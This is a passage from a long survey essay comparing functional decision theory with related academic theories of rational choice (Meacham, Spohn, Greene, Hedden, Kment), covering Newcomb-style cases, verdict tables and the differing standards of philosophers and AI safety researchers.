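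The colon in the formula has a different meaning in each version. In the evidential version, *c*<sub>0</sub>(*w* : *π*) is her initial confidence in *w* given that she follows *π*. In the causal version, it is the probability of *w* on the causal supposition that she follows *π*. UDT and the form of FDT that its authors prefer have the same structure, but in both the supposition is that the agent's decision function selects *π*.

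A betting case from Arntzenius shows how much the strategy matters. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win or lose. A follower of EDT bets on the Red Sox either way, to win $2 instead of $1 if she hears "win", and to lose $1 instead of $2 if she hears "lose". She expects to lose $7 over the series, while a follower of CDT ignores the predictor, bets on the Yankees and expects to gain $7.

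Under the evidential version of Meacham's theory, the agent compares strategies before the predictor has said anything:

Always back the Yankees: 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70 a game

Always back the Red Sox: 0.1 × $2 − 0.9 × $1 = −$0.70 a game

So she backs the Yankees whatever she hears. The same method deals with Soares and Levinstein's termite letter. If *t* is the initial chance of termites, the two strategies have these expected costs:

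Pay on receiving the letter: *t* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *t*) × $1,000

Refuse: *t* × $1,000,000

She refuses, as Fiona does. She also climbs Olympus and buys the random coin, since ordinary EDT already recommends both. So Soares and Levinstein's main counterexamples don't refute a theory that they cite. To distinguish it from FDT, they would need a case like the smoking lesion, which they had chosen to avoid. In that case, even a strategy of smoking may be evidence that one has the lesion.

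Several people objected to Meacham that an agent should do what seems reasonable by her current beliefs, not her initial ones. He replies that the objection begs the question if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility in the standard way. He adds that agents who follow his theory do use what they have learned, because a strategy can prescribe different acts for different beliefs. Demski gave much the same reply to MacAskill's sandwich example.

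Meacham is less sure what the initial beliefs are. He thinks it would be arbitrary to use the first beliefs a person actually had, and prefers those she ought to have if she had no evidence. He also mentions a suggestion to use the initial beliefs of an ideal subject in her situation. These alternatives are at least more definite than the "natural" starting point the MIRI employee proposed for FDT. Bomb is a problem for Meacham's theory too, because before the agent sees the bomb, the better strategy is to take Left. It may even be a worse problem for him, because he says we should accept such a theory to the extent that its prescriptions are intuitively correct.

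### One choice for two people

In 1983, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter came close to the idea that one person's choice settles what a duplicate does. None of the four philosophers above builds a theory on that idea. Hofstadter argued in *Scientific American* that if reason dictates an answer to a prisoner's dilemma, all perfectly rational players will find it. Each should therefore choose between a world in which everyone cooperates and one in which everyone defects, and so should cooperate. He called this reasoning *superrationality*.

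Hofstadter had twenty acquaintances play the prisoner's dilemma, each making one choice that applied to all nineteen opponents. Two cooperators got $3 each, two defectors got $1 each, and a defector facing a cooperator got $5 while the cooperator got nothing. Fourteen people defected and earned $43 each (6 × $5 + 13 × $1). The six cooperators earned $15 each (5 × $3). If all twenty had cooperated, each would have earned $57.

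Hofstadter was describing ideal reasoners, so the result doesn't refute him. But his argument gives a player a reason to cooperate only if she expects the others to reason as she does, and fourteen of these players didn't reach his conclusion. FDT has the same difficulty, because Fiona has no measure of how similar another person's reasoning is to hers.

In a comment on Schwarz's post, a reader recommended a neglected paper by the philosopher John Leslie, "Ensuring Two Bird Deaths with One Throw" (1991). In Leslie's example, killing a bird with a stone ensures that your perfect clone kills one too. According to the reader, Leslie calls this relation "quasi-causation" and applies it to Newcomb's problem. It resembles subjunctive dependence in that neither thrower physically affects the other. But Leslie's throwers are alike in every respect, while Yudkowsky and Soares's calculators may share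 only the sum they compute. Subjunctive dependence can therefore hold between an agent and a predictor who is otherwise nothing like the agent. It also raises the question of what makes two computations the same, which hardly arises for perfect clones.

### How the verdicts compare

In the table below, "implied" marks a verdict that follows from a theory's principle but that its author is not known to have given. "Open" means that no verdict follows from the theory without further assumptions.

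| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent Newcomb, both boxes full | Twin's dilemma | What links the agent to the other party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained maximisation | one box (implied) | one box (implied) | cooperate | her own disposition, if others can detect it |
| Resolute choice | open; one box if she resolved on it before the prediction | open; the same | open; cooperate if she resolved to | her own earlier plan |
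| Disposition-based theory | one box | one box (implied) | cooperate (implied), if her disposition also shaped her twin's | her own disposition at the critical point |
| CDT with binding | one box if she binds herself before the prediction, otherwise both | the same | defect, unless she binds herself before the twin is copied (implied) | the effects of binding |
| Cohesive theory, causal version | one box if the prediction comes after her starting point, otherwise both (implied) | the same (implied) | defect, unless her strategy affects the twin (implied) | the effects of her own strategy |
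| Cohesive theory, evidential version | one box (implied) | one box (implied) | cooperate (implied) | her own strategy, as evidence |
| Superrationality | open | open | cooperate | reasoning shared with the other players |
| Quasi-causation | one box (implied) | open | cooperate (implied) | her likeness to a duplicate |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate | a function shared with others |

Meacham considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor made her prediction before the agent was born. He says that a causal decision theorist who can bind herself will still take both boxes, because binding can't influence the prediction, while an evidential decision theorist who can bind herself will take only one. The evidential version of his theory therefore agrees with FDT in this case, but causal theories of dispositions and plans don't.

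Suppose an agent was born already knowing what both boxes contain. Meacham says that even an evidential decision theorist who can commit herself in advance will then take both, since there was never a time when one-boxing would have been evidence of a larger payoff. Fiona, who follows FDT, could still take only box B, because in her diagram its contents depend on her decision function, whatever she believed at the start.

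### What is new in FDT

None of FDT's verdicts in the table is new, and neither is the idea of choosing a strategy as if the agent had not yet made its observations. Some of the supporting arguments also have precedents. Brian Skyrms asked in 1982 whether a theory of choice would recommend itself. Meacham considers this question for agents who learn in the standard way, keep the same values, and don't expect to depart from their theory. He finds that EDT does not recommend itself in transparent Newcomb, and that CDT does not recommend itself in Satan's Apple, which involves no predictor.

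He also states the complaint that two-boxers end up poor more precisely than Yudkowsky and Soares do. He says a theory has a problem if its ideal followers can foresee that one choice would generally leave them richer but will still make the other choice when the time comes. This version doesn't require a definition of a fair problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares say people have known "for some time" that it is possible to outperform CDT and EDT. Their stated contribution is "a single simple decision rule" that does so in a principled way, without adjustments for each new problem. Meacham's theory is also a single rule, so their contribution has to be the particular rule they propose. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* identified the difference when he called Yudkowsky's earlier theory more or less CDT with a different account of counterfactuals.

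The new part of FDT is its account of what would follow if a mathematical function had a different output. Gauthier, McClennen and Fisher didn't need that supposition, and Meacham used kinds of supposition that philosophers already had. Hofstadter thought that shared reasoning links people who never interact, but he applied this idea to players in a game and didn't build it into a general formula for expected utility. Yudkowsky, Dai and Drescher did much of the work of extending it to predictors before 2017, and Yudkowsky and Soares credit all three. FDT's account lets Fiona smoke despite the lesion and also take one box from a predictor who finished work before she was born. Neither version of Meacham's theory clearly allows both choices.

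So FDT is more than a restatement of Gauthier or Fisher, and Schwarz claimed only a close resemblance. But its authors have not yet shown how to make the supposition that sets FDT apart. Without that supposition, the formula for the policy version of FDT leaves the same term unspecified as Meacham's does, and Meacham could already specify that term in two ways.

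## Academic philosophers who hold similar views

A philosopher can agree with functional decision theory (FDT) in three ways. She can accept its verdicts about which boxes to take, even if she rejects everything else Yudkowsky and Soares say. She can share their standard of success, on which a better theory is one whose followers get more of what they want. Or she can accept their reason for taking one box, which is that the choice and the prediction are outputs of the same function. Meacham agrees with many of FDT's verdicts but not with that reason. Kocurek grants the verdicts only for the sake of discussion, and Levinstein now writes about the theory as an outsider. A few other academics come close to FDT in one of these ways.

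### Spohn's decision variable

Soares and Fallenstein credit Wolfgang Spohn, a philosopher at the University of Konstanz, with independently reaching one of FDT's central ideas. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), Spohn argues that causal decision theorists should take one box in Newcomb's problem. He had been an ardent two-boxer since 1976, but the standard excuse for ending up poor, that the predictor rewards irrationality, came to sound self-pitying to him. He writes that it must be "poor rationality that complains about the reward for irrationality".

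His argument is easiest to follow in Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. This evening a scientist offers you $10,000 if, by midnight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin will make you feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm. She checks your intention with a brain scanner, and she pays whether or not you drink. By noon you will have no reason to drink. You know this now, so it seems you can't form the intention.

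Spohn thinks this reasoning ignores the decision itself, which is an event with its own effects. If you really decide before midnight, your decision causes both the scanner's reading and tomorrow's drinking. Being decided, in his sense, includes refusing to reconsider. So you weigh $10,000 against a few hours of sickness, decide to drink, and do so the next day without reconsidering.

Spohn treats Newcomb's problem the same way. In the usual causal diagram, no arrow connects the act with the prediction. Spohn adds a variable for the agent's decision situation, meaning the beliefs and desires she decides from and the intention she forms. One arrow runs from this variable to her act and another to the prediction. Both arrows represent ordinary causation, in which causes precede their effects.

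To work out what she should do, he then removes the new variable:

1. The decision situation causes both the prediction and the act, so the two are correlated.
2. Anyone who deletes a common cause from a diagram has to draw an arrow between its effects to preserve the correlation.
3. Normally this arrow would run from the earlier effect to the later one, here from the prediction to the act.
4. But an agent who is choosing an act deletes all arrows that lead into it, so the correlation would vanish and she would take both boxes.
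5. Spohn therefore draws the arrow from the act to the prediction, although the prediction came first.
6. With this arrow in place, one-boxing has the higher expected utility, so she takes one box.

He calls the arrow in step 5 a "shadow arrow". It represents the common cause that has dropped out of the diagram, not backwards causation. He argues that the timing of a decision's other effects makes no difference to the causal structure, so it would be arbitrary to keep the link with effects that come after the act and lose the link with those that come before it.

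A two-boxer can object to this step. Ellery Eells had already put the agent's decision into the diagram and still concluded that she should take both boxes. In his version, an earlier factor influences both her decision and the prediction. Once she knows her own beliefs and desires, her act gives her no further evidence about that factor, and so none about the box. The same argument seems to work against Spohn, who also holds that an agent knows her decision situation when she decides. He leaves this knowledge out of the simplified diagram on the ground that it doesn't affect which act is best, and he and Eells disagree about whether that is true.

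Spohn denies that he has become an evidential decision theorist. He would smoke in the lesion case, and would advise against it only if the desire to smoke caused cancer by some route that didn't involve cigarettes. In that case a rational person wouldn't have the desire.

Newcomb's problem has a difficulty that the toxin puzzle lacks, because the agent usually hears about the boxes after the predictor has made its prediction. Spohn suggests that she was committed to one-boxing all along by being rational, and that deliberating shows her this. He compares this commitment to the belief that no polar bears live in Africa, which most people held before they considered the matter. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account. Schwarz reads him as recommending that we bind ourselves to one-boxing in advance, in case we meet such a predictor.

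Spohn agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that the agent should take one box in Newcomb's problem, and he shares their dissatisfaction with the idea that rational agents end up poor. His reason for one-boxing is different, because he holds that a decision situation is a state of someone's mind at a particular time and can influence only what comes later. His argument therefore fails if the predictor finished before the agent was born, since her decision can't then influence the prediction. Fiona, who follows FDT, still takes one box in that case. An advantage of Spohn's account is that, unlike FDT, it never requires supposing that a mathematical function had a different output.

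*Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, a reply to Spohn, also supports one-boxing, but it does so by adding non-causal knowledge to a causal diagram. This approach is closer in form to FDT, whose diagrams combine causal and logical arrows.

### Greene's experiments

Preston Greene holds the academic view closest to FDT on the standard of success. In *Success-First Decision Theories*, a chapter in Arif Ahmed's edited volume on Newcomb's problem, Greene (2018) proposes that philosophers test theories of choice much as pharmacists test drugs. A pharmacist varies the treatment, holds other factors fixed, and sees who recovers. A decision theorist can do this in a thought experiment by working out the results from the description of the problem.

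He takes the approach from the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked pairs of people in separate rooms to name "heads" or "tails", with a prize for both if they matched. Picking at random wins half the time. Most people say "heads" and do much better, though it is hard to derive this strategy from axioms about rational choice. Schelling concluded that the best rule players can find is rational, however they justify it.

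A decision problem describes what an agent believes, but those beliefs don't determine what she will actually win. In his original story, Nozick says only that the agent has enormous confidence in the predictor. So in these experiments, Greene first specifies the agent's beliefs, then imagines a situation in which they are accurate and she has unlimited time to think, and finally calculates the average results.

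The outcome depends on what the experimenter varies. If she varies the *act* and holds fixed everything it doesn't cause, including the contents of the boxes, two-boxing always pays $1,000 more. If she instead varies the *decision theory* the agent follows, starting from when the agent could have adopted it, the prediction changes with the theory, and followers of one-boxing theories usually get the million. Greene concludes that a person who cares only about causes can still take one box, if she considers the effects of following a theory.

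Greene's approach explains several of FDT's verdicts. Agents who follow one-boxing theories also do better when the boxes are transparent. In the smoking lesion, neither smoking nor the theory an agent follows affects who has the lesion, so a theory that forbids smoking only deprives its followers of a pleasure. Greene would also have the agent in Death in Damascus buy the random coin.

Greene varies theories rather than acts because he finds it odd to regard an agent's rationality as one more obstacle to getting what she wants. He thinks that among people with the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck, those who tend to do best should count as the most rational. His dissertation, *Rationality and Success* (2013), had already questioned whether rational agents must give special authority to the present moment. A committed two-boxer can grant that both experiments are well designed and still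 say that rationality concerns acts. Greene replies that she should then accept that rational agents sometimes end up worse off. He thinks she shouldn't claim that the predictor rewards irrationality, because it rewards people for a predicted act, and anyone who thinks that act is irrational has to argue for that separately.

Greene also replaces Yudkowsky and Soares's undefined notion of a fair problem with a test that excludes cases in which the rewards refer essentially to the theory an agent follows. We learn no more about CDT from a demon who kills its followers than we learn about a flu drug from a poisoner who targets everyone taking it. Greene's test is clearer than "fair", but it protects FDT from fewer counterexamples. Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon pays people who would take both boxes in the ordinary problem, appears to pass the test, because the demon's payments depend on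 a predicted choice and not on a theory. This doesn't conflict with Greene's view, since he suspects that no theory does best in every legitimate experiment.

His remarks on FDT come at the end of a discussion of Meacham. To get one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the lesion case, Greene argues, Meacham's theory needs its causal version. But then the agent has to consult the beliefs she would have with no evidence at all, including beliefs about what time it is. If the prediction took place at noon on 1 July 2017, a one-boxing strategy helps only if she is located before then. With a nearly perfect predictor and the usual prizes, she should adopt that strategy if her probability of being earlier is above

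$1,000 / $1,000,000 = 0.1%

Greene doubts that there is a definite answer to how probable this is for someone without evidence. He also objects that the answer shouldn't matter, since one-boxing theories are more profitable whatever it is. He says FDT "might" solve the problem because it relies on logical counterfactuals about a decision function rather than on causation and time. In a footnote, he adds that FDT's motivations seem to match Meacham's perfectly, and that his own experiments are the best way to judge whether FDT delivers what it promises.

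That is encouraging, but not an endorsement. Greene's standard also gives FDT no support in one of the cases where it differs most from its rivals. If the predictor made its prediction before the agent was born, no theory she adopts can have influenced it. Greene says that an experiment on such a case would measure the effects of an "agent generator", something that produces agents, rather than how rationally those agents decide. FDT avoids Meacham's difficulty about time by ignoring when the prediction was made, but Greene thinks the timing determines whether we are testing a decision theory at all.

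### Hedden and dependence without causation

Brian Hedden looks like an ally of FDT because he separates rational choice from causation. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory* (2023), he holds that an agent should evaluate an act by the outcomes that would be likely if she performed it. Philosophers have usually classed this view as a version of causal decision theory. Hedden thinks it is a different and better theory, because what an act causes can differ from what depends on it.

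Boris Kment, a philosopher at Princeton, uses a case to distinguish what an act causes from what would happen if you did it. You and Mary each have a button. If either of you presses one today, officials will improve the world tomorrow, and they ignore any later press. You are certain that Mary will press hers this evening. If you press first, you cause the improvement, but it would have happened anyway. If you don't care who causes it, you have no reason to press. Judging acts by what would happen if you did them therefore gives the right answer here, while judging them by the results they cause does not.

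Hedden also points to acts that constitute a good outcome instead of causing it. For example, when someone repays a loan as promised, her payment is itself the keeping of the promise, not a cause of it.

Hedden, like Yudkowsky and Soares, counts some dependence that isn't causal. As Schwarz noticed, parts of their manuscript read like a theory of this kind with surprising counterfactuals. But their case for one-boxing in Newcomb's problem depends entirely on those counterfactuals, and Hedden's rule doesn't supply them. On the standard account of counterfactuals, the contents of box B would be the same whichever act the agent chose, so his rule favours two-boxing.

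Determinism matters less here than one might expect. Even if a deterministic agent could have acted differently only if the past had been different, that difference could be as small as a few particles in slightly different places, and it need not alter what the predictor put in the box. For Fiona, the prediction varies because her function's output varies, however little else has to change.

In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow rejects Hedden's distinction. He points out that the earliest versions of CDT used counterfactuals and hardly mentioned causation. If Gallow is right, Hedden has defended CDT under another name. Even if Gallow is wrong, Hedden's theory resembles FDT in form but agrees with it about predictors only if we add FDT's unusual counterfactuals.

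### Kment's mixture of two theories

Kment's own theory departs further from CDT. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, starts from bets devised by Ahmed, including this one. Let *P* be the proposition that yesterday's state of the world, together with the laws of nature, guarantees that you will keep your arm down. You are certain that determinism is true, and you face these payoffs:

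| | *P* is true | *P* is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Keep it down | $1 | −$10 |

Raising your arm pays $9 more in each column, and you can't affect the past or the laws, so under standard CDT you should raise it. But if you raise it, *P* is false and you lose a dollar, whereas if you keep it down, *P* is true and you win a dollar. Kment and Ahmed think you should obviously keep it down. The bet has much the same structure as Newcomb's problem, but without a predictor.

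Kment's diagnosis is that causal decision theorists misuse a sound idea. An agent should hold fixed whatever her decision doesn't causally affect. In this bet, the laws and the past rule out the combinations worth $10 and −$10, so she shouldn't give those any weight. More generally, she should evaluate each act on the assumption that the facts she can't affect leave it possible. He shows that this amounts to a weighted average:

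$$U(A)=w_A\cdot EV(A)+(1-w_A)\cdot CV(A)$$

Here *EV(A)* is the value of act *A* according to EDT, assuming that facts beyond her influence determine what she does. *CV(A)* is its value according to counterfactual decision theory, assuming that they do not. The weight *w<sub>A</sub>* is her probability that such facts determine what she does, given that *A* is possible for her.

It follows that someone who is certain that her act is determined should take one box, and someone who is certain that it isn't should take both. What about everyone in between? Suppose an agent is 10% confident that her act is determined, and thinks that, if so, it is equally likely to be either choice. When she evaluates one-boxing, she sets aside the 5% chance that she is determined to take both boxes. That leaves a 5% chance out of 95% that she is determined to take one, so *w* is about 5.3%. It is the same for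 two-boxing. If the predictor is right 99% of the time when people's acts are determined, the advantage of one-boxing is

0.0526 × $979,000 − 0.9474 × $1,000 ≈ $50,600

Under these assumptions, she should take one box as long as she is more than about 0.2% confident in determinism. Few people could honestly claim to be about 99.8% sure that determinism is false. So although Kment presents his theory as a hybrid, it recommends taking one box to nearly everyone when the prizes are the usual ones.

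Kment's theory also agrees with FDT in some versions of the twin prisoner's dilemma. If an agent is certain that the past and the laws of nature guarantee that she and her twin will choose alike, she compares only mutual cooperation with mutual defection, and cooperates. It doesn't matter whether the facts behind a prediction date from before she was born, since Kment asks only whether they are beyond her influence.

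But Kment's reasons have little in common with FDT's. Fiona's choice doesn't depend on whether physics is deterministic. If a little genuine randomness in her brain makes her act undetermined, a good model of her reasoning still depends on her decision function, so she takes one box, while Kment's agent would take both. The theories also disagree about the smoking lesion, where Fiona smokes regardless. Kment says that if facts beyond an agent's influence determine whether she smokes, she should reason as a follower of EDT does, which means giving up cigarettes unless the tickle defence succeeds.

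Kment also judges decision theories by a different standard from FDT's. He wants a theory that gives the right verdicts in the cases and explains why they are right, and he never argues that people who follow his theory would end up richer.

### A recent defence

None of these four defends FDT itself. The LessWrong commenter's claim about philosophers in industry is hard to assess without names, but one reply to Bentham's Bulldog offers a little evidence. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, posted on the Alignment Forum, is by someone who claims to be "just barely, a published academic decision theorist" and volunteers to be counted as a supporter of the theory.

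The post supports FDT's aims and many of its verdicts, but concedes that the theory may be badly defined and proposes building well-defined variants that achieve what it was meant to achieve. It sketches a "pragmatic" version intended to avoid the problems that MacAskill and Schwarz raised, and looks more closely at what predictors do when they forecast choices in situations that may never arise.

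### Where they part from FDT

These views differ most clearly when we vary when the predictor makes her prediction and whether a lesion replaces her. In the table, "implied" marks a verdict that follows from a theory but that the theory's author is not known to have given.

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Prediction made before the agent's birth | Smoking lesion | What the agent's choice is supposed to bring with it |
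|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spohn | one box | both boxes (implied) | smoke | the effects of her earlier decision |
| Greene | one box | not a test of her decision theory | smoke | the effects of following her theory |
| Hedden, with standard counterfactuals | both boxes (implied) | both boxes (implied) | smoke (implied) | whatever would be different if she acted differently |
| Kment | depends on her confidence in determinism | the same (implied) | the same (implied) | whatever the facts beyond her influence allow |
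| FDT | one box | one box | smoke | every output of her decision function |

Spohn and Greene both want rational agents to do well against predictors, and both explain how they can by appealing to an earlier cause, either the agent's decision or the theory she follows. Their explanations don't work when there is no such cause. Kment's account doesn't need one, but only because it uses EDT, and it therefore also accepts EDT's advice in the smoking lesion case. Hedden allows dependence without causation but leaves open which things depend on which. So far, only FDT and related theories from MIRI treat a shared function as enough to connect a choice with a prediction.

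## Why the two communities judge decision theories differently

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks much of this dispute is about what a decision theory is for. He has said that academics take little interest in theories like FDT partly because the two groups disagree about "what is the project of decision theory?" Several readers discussed this explanation with Buck Shlegeris, who then worked at MIRI, when he took questions on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2019.

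One reader sympathetic to CDT said that academic decision theorists want to know what makes a decision rational, whereas AI safety researchers mainly want to know what algorithm to build into a machine. This reader did not think anyone should build AI systems that always follow CDT, and knew of no CDT supporter who wanted to. A causal decision theorist and a defender of UDT would both build a machine that takes one box when the boxes are transparent. The reader concluded that AI safety researchers have no pressing need to settle which acts are rational.

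Another reader, who accepts FDT, replied that these are two ways of asking the same question. This reader argued that a good way of making decisions should not depend on whether it runs in a brain or on a chip, just as the rules of arithmetic are the same for people and calculators. The first reader agreed, but had meant the distinction between a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure, which applies whatever the agent is made of.

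### What MIRI says it is doing

MIRI researchers have described their work both as machine design and as a theory of rational action. Soares and Fallenstein began with the problem of designing a machine, but Yudkowsky and Soares call FDT's central idea a "normative principle for action", and Soares and Levinstein present FDT as a rival to the standard theories of rational action. Philosophers who read these papers as claims about which acts are rational are following the writers' own descriptions.

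Rob Bensinger says in *Comment on decision theory* that MIRI researchers study decision theory because puzzles about counterfactuals, updatelessness and coordination expose gaps in our understanding of good reasoning. He says the aim isn't "to make sure that AGI systems are decision-theoretic", where AGI means artificial general intelligence. MIRI's motivation is closer to the philosophers' project than one might expect from an institute concerned with AI.

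Soares moves between the projects within the same conversation, which MIRI published in 2017. He says he tends to evaluate CDT "as an algorithm", by asking what a machine would do if it followed the equation to the letter. But he also says that some people may lack the willpower to follow the "normatively correct decision theory", just as some may lack the willpower to follow the correct moral theory. He adds that even if no human could follow the correct theory, we could still build AI systems that did.

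MacAskill doubts that FDT is the best answer even to the engineering question. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he says that the best procedure to code into an AI will be much messier than CDT, EDT or FDT, and will depend on the AI's computing power and on particular facts about the world. A defender of FDT can accept this and say that engineers still need an ideal to approximate, but she would still have to show that FDT is the right ideal.

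### What each side accepts as evidence

Critics of FDT rely heavily on intuitions about cases such as Bomb, while its defenders often say they care more about results. Soares says that achieving practical goals matters more to him than "the intuitiveness of my local decisions". But he also relies on intuition when he argues against CDT, returning to the case of the blackmailer who already has a copy of an AI's source code. He grants that CDT is internally consistent, so no argument could move a perfect follower of CDT facing a predictor from her past. He addresses his argument to people who haven't settled on a theory, and it works only if they find it intuitively bad that the AI pays.

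General principles don't settle the dispute either. In Leonard Savage's framework, one of the foundations of standard decision theory, an act assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world, and an agent whose preferences satisfy Savage's axioms maximises expected utility. Demski points out two ways to put Bomb into this framework. If the states include only what the agent considers possible after seeing the bomb, the predictor plays no role and she should pay $100. If we use the probabilities from before she looked, the framework favours the policy of taking Left. Savage's theorem applies only after the states and acts have been specified, and the parties disagree about how to specify them.

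Both sides also appeal to performance. Schwarz notes that Yudkowsky and Soares judge patterns of behaviour by how good they are for the agent. Philosophers use a more limited version of this idea when they argue that a theory is defective if its followers accept a series of bets that is certain to lose them money. Jesse Clifton and a co-author, writing for people in AI safety, accept that it is bad to choose an option one is certain is worse than another. But they argue that the broader demand that a procedure "perform well" gives little guidance about which one to use.

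One argument about performance has appeared in an academic journal. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* cites a bet that Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer published in *The Philosophical Quarterly* in 2021. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The seller has put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would *not* take, and she is right 75% of the time. She can have predicted the purchase of at most one box, so at least one box contains money. A follower of CDT, who treats the contents as fixed, must therefore think that one of the boxes has at least a 50% chance of holding $3. Buying that box seems to be worth at least

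0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

But the box she buys is full only when the seller has made a mistake, so on average she gets

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

This case is more awkward for CDT than Newcomb's problem, because a follower of CDT could have kept her money by walking away. It doesn't favour FDT over EDT, since followers of both would refuse to buy.

Researchers at MIRI care more than most philosophers do about whether a theory can be turned into a program. Soares notes that a simple program for CDT would crash or run forever in Death in Damascus, where leaning towards either city gives it a reason to choose the other. Philosophers who offer CDT as a standard for acts may be less troubled by this, because CDT still ranks the options for any given set of beliefs. They would still have to say which beliefs the agent should act on, a question Joyce and Arntzenius tried to answer.

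By this test, however, FDT was behind CDT. Soares describes work at MIRI on programs that reason about one another, so that each program's beliefs depend on what the others will do. To avoid an endless regress, the researchers gave the programs access to a "reflective oracle", an idealised device that answers questions about what any of them will do, at random where necessary. They proved that stable beliefs always exist in this setting, but they used CDT for the proof, partly because nobody had a general algorithm for working out what would follow if a function had a different output.

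### Can a program have an urge to smoke?

A comment on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* shows how these habits lead people to read the same case differently. The commenter argues that it makes no sense to ask what FDT would do "if it had the smoking lesion", because FDT is a formula and can't have urges. On this view, an agent whose urge pushes her towards smoking isn't following FDT exactly, because the urge bypasses FDT, as in the murder lesion. We would need a different theory for agents who are unsure how their own minds work, and the commenter thinks it would be worth having because people are like this all the time.

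The commenter suspects that philosophers put verbal concepts before the mathematics. They discuss the tickle defence, or different formulations of CDT, as though these were aspects of one idea, when each is a separate piece of mathematics.

A philosopher could reply that the case was always about people, who have urges. The question also makes more sense for a program than the commenter allows. FDT takes the agent's values as given, so an engineer could represent the urge by making the program value smoking more highly, and the program would still follow FDT exactly. If the program could inspect its own values, the tickle defence would apply to it, and philosophers developed that defence without writing any code. But the commenter is right that one has to specify where in the agent the lesion acts, and the traditional story leaves this out.

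Soares gives an example in which the agent's program determines whether a claim about her can be true. She can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will hit her brain and make her do the opposite of what she normally would, in which case she will need a hospital visit costing $1,000. She is told that she takes the $100 if and only if a ray hits her. A follower of EDT reasons that taking the $100 would mean she had been hit, for a net loss of $900, so she takes the $1 and makes the claim true. A follower of CDT or FDT takes the $100, which makes the claim false.

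Soares concludes that a good algorithm makes bad situations impossible. He objects to evidential decision theory (EDT) because its followers can be trapped by being told certain things about themselves. Philosophers more often take the described situation as given and ask what the agent should do in it. Those who do will find Soares's answer evasive, while he will think they have left out part of the problem.

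### The argument from expert opinion

Bentham's Bulldog thinks that the attitude of academics is itself a reason to doubt FDT. He says that many beginners find something like FDT attractive, while nearly all the experts who have studied such views reject them. His argument is roughly this:

1. Nearly all academic decision theorists who have considered FDT, or views like it, reject them.
2. If nearly all the experts who have considered a view reject it, other people should doubt it unless they can explain why the experts are wrong.
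3. Defenders of FDT have no good explanation.
4. So other people should doubt FDT.

The best-known data on philosophers' views on these problems come from the PhilPapers surveys, which David Bourget and David Chalmers ran in 2009 and 2020. In 2009, about 31% of the professional philosophers who responded accepted or leaned towards taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and 21% favoured one box. The rest gave some other answer, often because they didn't know the problem well enough. Among the roughly thirty specialists in decision theory, 61% favoured two boxes and 26% favoured one. In 2020, 39% of all respondents favoured two boxes and 31% favoured one.

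Most of the specialists who answered in 2009 rejected FDT's verdict in Newcomb's problem, the most famous case, and about a quarter shared it. These figures don't show how many people accept FDT, because a one-boxer may follow EDT or have no theory at all. Neither survey included a question about FDT, and no other survey of philosophers seems to have done so.

So the first premise rests on impressions and a small number of publications. Bentham's Bulldog counted zero supporters, but *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* offers its author as one, though of a revised theory. The same post says that counting supporters misses researchers who don't accept FDT but publish the sort of mathematics it needs. In work by Moshe Tennenholtz, for example, players submit programs that can read each other's code, and a program can cooperate when it finds that the other is identical to it. Later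 researchers built programs that cooperate even when their code differs. This work shows that the idea of matching algorithms can be studied rigorously, but not that these researchers think such a match should guide a rational person's choice.

Another reply, *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, defends FDT's verdicts and accuses critics of scrutinizing FDT in a way they would never scrutinize other ways of making decisions. But it sets aside the question of what would follow if a function had a different output, because its author knows too little about the research. Many of the experts' complaints concern that question.

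A similar argument came up in a 2017 debate about epistemic modesty, the view that one should usually defer to experts even when their arguments seem weak. A defender of modesty used MIRI's decision theory as a test case. He said that some academic decision theorists had attended MIRI's workshops or read its papers, and their opinions ranged from lukewarm to scathing. He thought it more likely that the rationality community had gone down a dead end than that a whole profession had missed a breakthrough. He added that philosophers had known similar approaches for decades, from the logical positivists and W. V. Quine, and had not found them especially persuasive.

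His opponent replied that the resemblance to Quine was loose. He thought people used to treating minds as software and evidence in terms of probability might have an advantage on several related problems, and that few philosophers had combined these ideas. He also recommended the two papers on FDT published that year, which he considered much better introductions than Yudkowsky's older paper. The defender of modesty admitted that he wasn't a decision theorist and hadn't examined the arguments himself. His evidence about expert opinion was mostly secondhand, and much of it concerned work that predated the two papers.

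Expert opinion should probably count for more on some of these questions than on others. Training helps with the technical question of whether FDT is well defined, and FDT's defenders largely concede that it is not. People have less reason to defer to Schwarz's expertise on whether a man should ruin himself to avoid paying a dollar, because Schwarz himself thinks neither side can prove its answer from neutral premises.

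### Outsiders, journals and vocabulary

Defenders of FDT could answer the third premise with a social explanation of the experts' attitude, such as that academics ignore outsiders. The history of the papers provides little evidence for this, since a leading journal published one of them and Schwarz denies that the other failed because of who wrote it. Meacham's theory provides a better test, since it gives many of the same verdicts in the profession's own vocabulary. According to the July 2026 post on "commitment theory", Meacham's theory never got much traction either. If philosophers also resist these verdicts when an insider defends them, MIRI's outsider status can't be the main reason.

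More plausibly, many philosophers have never looked closely at FDT. Its developers sent little to journals, and the supporter who answered Shlegeris's readers in 2019 said that MIRI wasn't very good at talking with philosophers and had too many competing priorities to put in the effort. This would explain why so few academics have written about FDT, but not why most of those who have are critical.

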